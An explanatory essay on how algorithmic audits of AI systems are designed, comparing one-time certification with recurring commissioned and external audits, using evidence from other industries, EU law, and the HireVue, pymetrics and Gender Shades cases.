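# One-time certification or ongoing external audits: what algorithmic auditing scholars argue and what has been tried

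## What an algorithmic audit is, and the two choices in designing one

An algorithmic audit, also called an AI audit, is an independent assessment of a named AI system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the system. The system might be software that ranks job applicants, a service that identifies faces, or the code that decides which Facebook users see an advertisement. Journalists, academics, regulators, campaign groups and consulting firms all carry out these audits, and some of their findings have led to lawsuits, redesigns or the withdrawal of a product.

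Audits are routine in finance, health care and food safety, where long-standing rules set who may audit, how often, and what happens afterwards. AI has few such rules, and researchers have spent several years arguing about what they should be. These researchers include Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI; Sasha Costanza-Chock, a scholar of design; and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin. They lean toward ongoing outside audits over one-time certification, but none of their main papers focuses on how often audits should happen. They write much more about who the auditor is, what the auditor can see and whether anyone acts on the result.

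How often someone audits a system and who hires the auditor are separate questions. For example, a company can pay a friendly firm to audit it every year, while an independent newspaper can examine a system only once.

### What auditors do

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audit work by journalists, law firms, consultancies, governments and civil society. They count an assessment as an audit only if the people doing it are operationally separate from the team that built the system, so an in-house team can qualify if it is sufficiently separate from the engineers. The audit must also have a specific target, such as a product in use or a public dataset that stands in for one. They exclude studies of toy models that researchers trained for their own papers and abstract studies of fairness that don't consider consequences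 for anyone.

They divide an audit into four stages. In *harms discovery*, the auditor decides which system to examine, who it might harm and how. For example, rejected applicants may have complained that a résumé-scoring tool marks women down. In *standards identification*, the auditor chooses the standard to judge the system by. It can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as precise as the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. In *performance analysis*, the auditor measures the system against that standard, and the quality of the measurement depends heavily on what data the auditor can get. In *audit communication and advocacy*, the auditor takes the findings to people who can act on them, such as the company's own lawyers and engineers, a regulator or the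 public.

Not every audit goes through all four stages. The early stages get less attention than the measurement, but they limit what the measurement can find. If an auditor never asks how the tool treats disabled applicants, repeating the same test will not reveal it.

### Who audits, and who pays

Auditors sort audits into first-, second- and third-party, a convention that predates AI. AI researchers use the same labels but disagree on what they mean. Two papers from 2022 define them differently, even though Raji co-wrote both.

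*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the company. A company's own staff perform first-party audits, its contractors perform second-party audits, and auditors with no contractual relationship with the company perform third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to the older convention. It defines a second-party audit as one that a business partner carries out or pays for, as when a city buying facial recognition software has the product checked for bias. A third-party auditor is an "ostensibly independent" party engaged specifically to do the audit, and the audited company may be the one that engages it.

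The difference affects how real cases are classified. In 2018 Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of a third-party audit. Under the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?* it is a second-party audit, because BSR was under contract. The label also has commercial value. Researchers objected in an open letter when the hiring-software company pymetrics advertised an audit it had funded as "third-party".

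Raji and colleagues recognize the problem and add another distinction. Internal oversight is done by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, and external oversight is done by people with none. Birhane and colleagues use the same distinction. It is clearer, although an outside consultancy hired by the company oddly counts as "internal".

From here on, a *commissioned* audit is one done by an outside firm that the audited company chooses and pays. An *external* audit is one done by somebody with no contract with the company, such as a journalist, academic, civil society group or regulator. A company's audits of itself are *in-house*. The word "independent" doesn't distinguish commissioned from external audits, since lawmakers and companies apply it to commissioned auditors as well.

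Commissioned auditors can get access to a system's internals, but the client sets the terms and may control what they publish. External auditors choose their own questions but usually have to work without that access. Birhane and colleagues note that external auditors struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation and that companies sometimes retaliate against them. Arrangements between these two are possible. For example, a public body could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

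*Certification* is approval of a system, while *accreditation* is recognition that an auditor is qualified. An accredited auditor may refuse to certify a system, and a company may advertise a certificate from a firm that nobody has vetted. Writers sometimes say "certified" auditors when they mean accredited ones.

### When, and how often

Audits also differ in when they happen. An *ex ante* audit takes place before deployment, and an *ex post* audit takes place after the system is in wide use. Birhane and colleagues add a middle case, *in media res*, during a cycle of redesign and limited release. One-time certification, a single assessment after which a system counts as approved, usually happens *ex ante*. A recurring audit takes place at set intervals or after set events while the system is in use.

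An invented case shows why one assessment may not be enough. An auditor tests the résumé tool in January and finds that it passed 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 270 of 1,000 female applicants on to a recruiter. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, so the tool gets its certificate. In the spring, the employer begins to recruit people returning to work after years of caring for children. This adds 500 women to the next round of applicants, and the tool passes only 45 of them because it gives low marks for gaps in employment. Results for all other applicants stay the same. The women's rate is now 315 out of 1,500, or 21%, which is only 70% of the men's 30%, so the tool no longer satisfies the rule.

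The software has not changed. The January result still correctly describes January's applicants, but the employer is now using the tool on different people. The result could also stop applying if the vendor retrained the model on new data, or if a different employer bought the tool and set a higher pass mark.

How soon anyone notices depends on the kind of check. A yearly audit would catch the problem the following January. An audit triggered only by software updates would miss it, because there was no update. Continuous monitoring, the steady collection of outcome records and incident reports between audits or instead of them, could show within weeks that the women's rate was falling. But someone would have to check the records, which the company normally holds.

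Putting frequency and the auditor's relationship to the company side by side gives four combinations, all of which exist.

| | Commissioned | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Once** | BSR's review, for Google, of a celebrity face recognition system before release | The news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a score that predicts reoffending |
| **Recurring** | Yearly audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act | Repeated tests by academics and journalists of how Facebook delivers job and housing advertisements |

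The two choices are connected in a way the table doesn't show. External auditors can rarely test a product before its release, because the public can't use it yet and the auditors have no contract giving them access. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists audits by researchers and civil society as happening after deployment, and only regulators as able to audit before or after. A check before release therefore needs either a commissioned auditor or a public authority with legal powers. External audits also may not be repeated. No law required anyone to test Facebook's advertising a second time, and the work continued because particular researchers and reporters stayed interested.

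### The case for a strong check before release

The best argument for relying mainly on pre-release approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the vendor. If nobody knows whether the résumé tool discriminates, a vendor that needs approval can't sell it until the vendor shows that it does no harm. Without that requirement, the tool can stay on sale until an agency, an applicant or a researcher shows that it does. Somebody bears the consequences of the uncertainty under either rule, and advocates of approval think it should be the company, which has the data, the engineers and the profits.

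*Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and the campaign organisations Accountable Tech and EPIC, argues that companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful." It rejects relying on corporate good will, on underfunded agencies or injured users to prove harm, or on audits after release. It says companies have cut their AI ethics teams and ignored internal warnings while professing ethical principles. Under its scheme, a developer would document how it looks for foreseeable harms and what it proposes to do about them, and would show that the product works as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving the product, and a public version of the documents would go into a federal database.

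They model this on the approval of new drugs, in which a company must complete animal studies and three phases of human trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. They also distrust audits as the main instrument of regulation, especially in-house and commissioned ones, because they think these entrench the largest firms, burden small ones and hinder regulators. They mostly assert this rather than show it, but their argument about the burden of proof does not depend on it. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quoted that argument with approval in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) and added that the responsibility should be ongoing.

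The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) develops the drug comparison in more detail. The institute, a British research body, used 20 expert interviews and a literature review to study what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), particularly from how it regulates the riskiest class of medical devices. The report focuses on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. It recommends that regulators set up an approval gate for these models, with third-party audits as part of the process, and a further gate for applications in critical areas. Regulators would examine the key safety evidence themselves, and industry fees would help pay for the work.

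The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that compliance would be expensive, which might reduce competition and favor large incumbents, and that regulators might rely too much on industry for expertise. It also notes that the FDA mostly judges a device in a narrow context, whereas a foundation model has no single purpose to test it against. AI Now's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* similarly concludes that FDA-style approval is best suited to finished applications and faces possibly intractable problems with foundation models. This weakens the case for the institute's choice of where to place the main approval stage. It largely doesn't affect the case for requiring approval of hiring software before release, since an examiner can at least define what passing would mean.

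Both groups want oversight to continue after approval. AI Now and its co-authors want yearly assessments of civil rights and privacy effects after release, audits by third parties who have full access to the data and can query the system directly, and a public repository of the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls for continuous audits throughout the supply chain, compulsory reports of incidents and near misses, and powers to make companies suspend or retire a harmful model. The FDA itself monitors drugs after approval and requires a supplementary application when a manufacturer makes a significant change. So the strongest advocates of a check before release also advocate recurring audits. They differ from the audit researchers in emphasis, chiefly over how much good an audit can do once a product is earning money.

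### Two European models

European Union law contains a version of each approach. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, providers assess themselves. Certificates issued by an outside "notified body" last at most four or five years under the Act as adopted in 2024, depending on the type of system, and can be renewed after reassessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and providers must run a monitoring system throughout. The definition of a substantial modification, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers unplanned changes to the system that affect its compliance or alter its intended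 purpose. A change in the résumé tool's applicants would apparently not qualify, so the provider's own monitoring would have to catch the problem. The Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The platforms hire the auditors, however, so Birhane and colleagues class them as internal. In the table's terms, these audits are recurring but commissioned.

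The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but its high-risk rules are not yet in effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed the rules in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. By October, the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in preparation.

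## The 2022 proposals for a system of outside audits

Raji co-wrote two papers on the design of audits in 2022. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini asked people in the field how they work and what obstacles they face. For *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues studied how audits work in industries that have had them much longer.

### What people in the field wanted

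Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits. They interviewed ten leading figures, used the interviews to write a survey, and sent it to contacts at all 189 organisations. They received 152 responses.

Most respondents had never done an audit; 56 had, and only 11 were third-party auditors. Ninety respondents were in the United States, while one auditor came from each of Africa, Asia and South America. Eight of the ten interviews were with people who audited for their own employer or for paying clients, and only one was with an external auditor, a journalist. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what the field thought in 2022, but weak evidence about external auditors.

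Of the respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits, with 53% limiting the requirement to high-stakes systems and 42% applying it to all. They ranked a law requiring audits first among 13 possible regulations, followed by a duty to tell people when an automated system is making decisions about them, and then systematic reporting of harmful incidents. The three lowest-ranked options were a central body to oversee AI, formal accreditation of auditors, and certification of AI systems as having passed an audit.

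This ranking does not show that respondents opposed one-time certification, since someone who liked all 13 ideas would still have had to put something near the bottom. Certification could also be yearly, and the paper gives no figures on how often respondents thought audits should happen. Its authors come closest to the subject when they say that lawmakers should not let companies choose "whether, how, and when" to conduct audits.

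The auditors' complaints are more informative about timing. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time. Eighteen (42%) lacked access to reports of harm after deployment, and 17 (40%) lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make.

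More frequent audits would not fix these problems. In the earlier example of the résumé tool, an auditor who can't see the spring's decisions will miss the drop in the women's pass rate, whether the audit is yearly or monthly. If the employer is free to ignore the findings, next year's auditor may well find the same problem again. It is also hard to compare one audit with the next when only 7% of auditors use a standardized framework and set of tools. Auditors rarely publish their results, either. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, four linked to any results.

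*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends mandatory independent audits for companies that operate AI systems as well as those that own them. This makes sense for the résumé tool, because the employer's recruitment changed and the vendor might never have known. The paper also recommends notifying people, disclosing the main results, creating standard ways to report harm, and involving the communities most at risk.

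The last recommendation is to formalize the evaluation of auditors and consider accrediting them, even though 75 respondents had ranked accreditation last. Many auditors doubted that their peers' work was rigorous. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, worried that technically able people would accept a narrow assignment without noticing that the client was gaming the process. A legal mandate could make this worse by creating a market for cheap audits. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, expected "disingenuous businesses" to rush into the market if the law required audits without defining them.

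Accreditation has risks, so the paper recommends only considering it. It could give official standing to anyone who completes the paperwork. It could also exclude journalists, community groups and independent researchers, who are often the most motivated to expose a harmful system. The paper does not specify whether a professional association, a public agency or an international standards body should do the accrediting.

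### How other industries audit

Raji and colleagues compared 13 existing audit systems, almost all of them American, on five features of their design:

- **Target and scope:** how someone decides what to audit, and against which criteria.
- **Independence:** who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate.
- **Privileges:** what the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation.
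- **Professional standards:** what training, methods and accreditation the auditor needs.
- **Action afterwards:** whether anyone must publish the findings or respond to them.

The first of these headings includes a yes-or-no column for whether audits recur, and six of the 13 systems have a tick in it. Medical devices are arguably a seventh. The column is blank for them, but manufacturers in the FDA's audit program go through annual audits during a three-year certification process, so certification and recurring audits can be combined. A few of the systems combine recurrence and payment in very different ways.

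| What is audited | When | Who selects and pays the auditor | Must auditors rotate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies' accounts | Every year | The company | Yes |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | Every year | The company | Yes |
| Nursing homes | Every year, and more often after complaints or poor results | The regulator | No |
| Aviation safety disclosures | When a whistleblower reports a problem | The regulator | No |

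In five of the six recurring systems, the audited company selects and pays the auditor. The exception is nursing homes, which state agencies inspect as a condition of participation in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. A regulator also selects and pays the auditor in three other systems, but complaints or signs of risk trigger those audits. Raji and colleagues attribute this to agencies lacking the capacity to inspect everyone.

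Thirteen selected systems can't establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests a problem for anyone who wants audits to be both frequent and external. Somebody has to pay for a yearly check of every company, and the easiest solution is to charge the company, which creates a conflict of interest. Other industries try to limit this conflict with accreditation, which exists in every system in the comparison where the company selects and pays a third-party auditor. Rotating auditors is much less common.

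The paper briefly endorses repeated audits when discussing what should happen after an audit: "Repeated assessments, including after product release, can be effective at ensuring compliance." Its example is the series of tests which found that Facebook was still showing job and housing advertisements in a discriminatory way after it had promised to stop. Those tests are good evidence for repeated external audits, but they provide little evidence about a yearly audit by a firm the company has chosen.

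### When auditors come back

Some of the evidence that Raji and colleagues collected from other industries suggests that repetition can make audits less reliable, partly because auditors become familiar with the companies they audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the same supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when the team had less experience or training.

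Short and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of returning auditors. Auditors tend to look where they looked last time and so miss new problems, and they may become friendly with the managers, or even corrupt. The study counts the violations auditors reported, so it can't directly show how many they missed. Its finding is also about the same person returning, not about repeated audits, since a company could be audited every year by a new team.

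But with rotation, an auditor who has just worked out how a large platform stores its advertising data would have to hand over to someone who must learn it from scratch. The evidence from financial auditing, where the law requires the lead partner to rotate, is mixed. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found few benefits overall, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes.

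Companies can also prepare for an inspection they know is coming. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Research on nursing homes found that unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, while announced ones could be better at revealing organizational problems. If a yearly AI audit has a known date, an employer could similarly lower the résumé tool's pass mark for the weeks that the auditor will examine and raise it again afterwards. Records covering the whole year would make this harder if the employer could not edit them.

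Auditors can also be inconsistent. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. With that much disagreement, a better result in the second year might mean only that a different inspector came. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made these inspections more accurate and consistent, which supports professional standards even if accreditation alone guarantees little.

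### The Gujarat experiment

The most useful evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting factories there have had to submit an annual environmental audit since 1996. The existing system already required auditors to visit in three seasons of the year and the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, and it barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

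This system was strict on paper, but factories hired and paid their own auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, less than the cost of taking and analyzing the pollution samples at most factories. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. When independent engineers took their own readings at factories under the existing rules, they found that 29% of audits had falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below it.

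The trial covered 473 factories and put about half of them under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by taking their own on unannounced visits. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement still appeared when the researchers compared the same firms' work under both sets of rules, so it did not come simply from using more honest firms. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones cut their pollution the most.

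In the trial, Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, surprise checks and rewards for accuracy as a package, and they say the experiment can't separate the effects. Raji and colleagues therefore give payment too much of the credit when they describe the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without checks might not prevent bribery, and checks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still attracted customers.

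The trial did not vary how often audits took place, so we can't use it to judge whether yearly audits work better than a single one. But false reporting was widespread in Gujarat despite a yearly schedule, accreditation and a limit on repeat engagements, so audits there had in effect already become the rubber stamp that worried Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini.

How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Pollution has legal limits, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later. Some AI audits are similar, since a second auditor could recalculate selection rates from the same hiring records. A judgment about whether a system is safe enough is much harder to check this way. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

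An audit can also simply be bad, which neither rotation nor a tighter schedule would necessarily prevent. Short and colleagues recall a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Since the certificate was so recent, the audit had probably been bad in the first place, and repeating it every year would have produced more bad certificates.

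### The proposed system

Raji and colleagues propose a system meant to address selection, payment and access as well as repetition. It starts with a national incident reporting system, where people outside the company could file complaints about algorithms. Regulators would use the complaints to decide what to audit, and could offer contracts or bounties to outside auditors who investigated systems that drew repeated complaints. Complaints would then prompt audits instead of, or in addition to, a fixed schedule.

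Complaints can be a useful signal, and in nursing homes they predicted how well a home would do at later inspections. But some groups complain less than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets, so a city that relied on reports alone would neglect those neighborhoods. Harm from an algorithm is also harder to notice, because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved and can't see how it treated everyone else. Incident reports therefore depend on the duty to notify people when an algorithm is used on them, which survey respondents ranked second. Regulators would still need to look for harms that nobody reports.

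An audit oversight board, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would supervise the auditors. The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen feared losing a lucrative client. An AI board could vet auditors, set standards for their work, discipline rule-breakers, require auditor rotation and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also see significant benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. These are the parts of the proposal closest to the Gujarat reforms.

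Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of current AI audits. They want vetted outside auditors to have the data they need, with limits on its use, and some protection from lawsuits and corporate retaliation. Every audit system they compare gives auditors some access to confidential information, so they reject trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access. A company could, for instance, let an auditor send test cases to a model without handing over the model itself. They would open this access to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, because academics may choose new questions over those that matter to the people affected.

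*Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes an earlier version of the plan that included the incident reports, the board and the protected access. In it, Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could run the plan because the agency already had an incident database, a process for vetting outside auditors and enforcement powers. Raji also observed that companies usually do their internal audits before deployment. That gives outside auditors the distinct job of examining what happens once people are using the system.

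*Outsider Oversight* adds a register of audit results, which the public, or people vetted by the register's operator, could read at least in summary. The register would stop companies from hiding unwelcome findings behind confidentiality agreements. It would also let outsiders check whether a problem found in one audit was still there at the next, which is a large part of the reason to repeat audits. The PCAOB keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the defects within 12 months. A similar rule for AI companies could get them to fix the problems auditors find, and would supply the deadline that 65% of the surveyed auditors lacked.

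These proposals would be expensive to carry out. One study found that listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting requirements of the 2002 law, and small AI companies would struggle to pay a similar amount. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the parts of the design may depend on each other. Access, for example, may help only if the auditor is independent. They deliberately leave open whether the reforms should come through legislation, regulation or other means.

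### How long a conclusion stays valid

Neither 2022 paper sets an interval between audits or an expiry date for their conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address this directly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but for a different kind of audit, which covers the safety and security of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They think an accurate conclusion about such a company can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them, and people keep finding new ways to use them.

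They propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes, instead of auditing the whole company on one schedule. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behavior, its settings and patterns of use.

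Brundage and colleagues also keep certification but make it conditional. Each certificate would state the assumptions behind it, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and would define which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. A simpler alternative is a certificate with a fixed expiry date. Information security and aviation already use versions of conditional approval. In aviation, for example, an organization must apply to amend its certificate if its changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

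The value of such a certificate depends on which assumptions the auditor writes down. A certificate tied only to the résumé tool's software version would have remained valid through the spring. One that also specified the mix of applicants, or a minimum ratio between women's and men's pass rates, would have lapsed when the new applicants arrived. The auditor has to anticipate what might go wrong, so an audit that starts with a narrow idea of harm will produce a certificate that few changes can invalidate.

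Someone also has to notice when a condition has failed. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, backed by automated monitoring. They acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should trigger recertification, and that an AI system's behavior may shift too gradually for any single update to stand out. The certificate will be under review most of the time if the trigger is too sensitive, and will work much like a one-time approval if the trigger is too loose.

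The proposal leaves open who should pay the auditors. They would be outside firms or non-profits with deep access to confidential information, and for now the company they audit could still hire them, so their audits would be commissioned. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" modeled, like Raji's board, on the PCAOB. They call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the company they audit, with progress by the end of 2026.

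## Single and repeated audits of hiring software, facial analysis and Facebook advertising

In 2020 HireVue and pymetrics, which sell hiring software, each paid outsiders to audit a product once. Both audits were favorable, and both companies advertised the results. But the two teams of auditors had very different levels of access, and researchers who later obtained pymetrics's records found a problem that its audit could not have detected.

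### HireVue

In 2019, AI researchers called HireVue's facial analysis "digital snake oil." The company sought outside evaluations partly to build trust, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). It hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, which examined one use of the software in April and May 2020, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Candidates answered questions on a webcam and played games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest. The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds around an outcome the client chooses, such as sales.

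ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail, and then worked with HireVue on a list of fixes. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA reviewed the company's documents but did not analyze its data or test its models. ORCAA therefore relied on HireVue's documents to conclude that the assessments met the four-fifths rule. It also took the company's word for which fixes had been made.

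The conversations did lead to the discovery that the software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because the answers had too little content, and that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than others. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause. HireVue began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap, although ORCAA did not independently check the change. The audit deserves less credit for HireVue's best-known reform, dropping facial analysis. ORCAA says this began before the audit, and Birhane and colleagues note that HireVue announced changes only after the campaign group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

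Accounts differ on who set the audit's scope. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company was open to any audit and that ORCAA asked for a single use case. ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" one, while Birhane and colleagues say HireVue defined the scope. Perhaps ORCAA asked for one use case and HireVue chose which.

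HireVue controlled publication of the audit. ORCAA's website referred readers to HireVue for the report, and Brookings says they had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to read it. HireVue told critics that it had made the report public. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the use case "representative", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall." O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

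Critics call this *audit washing*, using a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable. Liz O'Sullivan, then at the monitoring company Arthur, thought HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field."

ORCAA defends the audit by arguing that HireVue didn't have to commission it, that most companies never commission one, and that documented software is easier to check than the private judgments of recruiters. This defense has some merit. Amazon found that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public, which learned of it from a Reuters reporter a few years later. Even a narrow published audit reveals more than Amazon did, but that doesn't excuse the press release.

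### pymetrics

Applicants for jobs at pymetrics's clients play short online games, and a model compares their play with that of the client's existing employees. Pymetrics said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked in summer 2020 whether its code did this, and they describe the audit in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

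The auditors, all from Northeastern University, had the source code and the working files for seven models built for clients. Pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random, and one came with its full data. The auditors also fed the system deliberately corrupted data, without telling pymetrics in advance, to see whether it would produce a biased model. The system either corrected for the bad data or failed to produce a model, and the auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

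Pymetrics and the auditors had agreed in advance that the audit would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black men or Asian women. The auditors also did not judge whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. They did not examine pymetrics's yearly checks of models already in use.

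pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. They kept the right to publish whatever they found, except confidential code, documents and data, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. The contract and budget are public, on a page by Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*.

Wilson and colleagues accepted that taking the company's money raised legitimate doubts about their objectivity. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to be auditors, and that unpaid work would exploit graduate students. This is a good argument for paying auditors, but the money need not come from the audited company. A central fund like the one in the Gujarat trial would also address the concern about unpaid work.

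The audit team wrote its report alone, but *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed version by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The open letter that objected to the "third-party" label cited this shared authorship as well as the funding.

Brookings considers the pymetrics audit much better than ORCAA's and thinks it relevant that the academics had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on clients. Two cases can't establish that income explains the difference, especially since the teams had different aims. But they do show how much one-time commissioned audits can vary.

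### What happened to real applicants

Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics's models had scored for 156 employers. Across all employers, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 90%, above the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold, and pymetrics's own researchers had reported similar results.

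The results were different when the researchers analyzed each position separately, as they understood the US guidelines to call for. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the models recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate for the most recommended group, and the difference was statistically significant. About 26% of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions. These gaps did not show up in the average because other positions had smaller gaps or none.

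This happened even though every model had to pass the four-fifths rule. One plausible explanation is that pymetrics tested its models on people who had played the games in the past, and they may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. Some clients also had customized models, which the 2020 audit did not cover. More generally, Bommasani and colleagues argue that a static audit of hiring software can't show what happens once employers are using it.

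The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, a period that includes the audit, so the results don't show that the software got worse after it passed. They suggest that the auditors checked the wrong thing. The auditors confirmed that the company ran its test correctly, and would probably have confirmed it again every year. But they left out the yearly checks of models in use, which were meant to cover each job's real applicants.

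Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race, and a ratio below 80% is a reason to investigate an employer but does not prove illegal discrimination. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. No audit of a single employer could reveal this harm. Different employers were relying on similar models, and pymetrics reused a candidate's game results for up to 330 days.

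The researchers needed pymetrics's consent to get the records, so their audit was not quite external, but the agreement barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing the research. The platform has moved from a single audit to repeated commissioned ones. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covered it under the city's hiring law, and the firm audited what appears to be the same platform again in 2025.

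### Facial analysis

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies people's gender from their faces, which they could do without the companies' consent. They compared the software's accuracy for groups defined by both skin color and gender, such as darker-skinned women. The limits agreed for the pymetrics audit would have ruled out such a comparison. They also named the companies, including IBM and Microsoft. Raji told The Markup that naming them was meant to start a public conversation.

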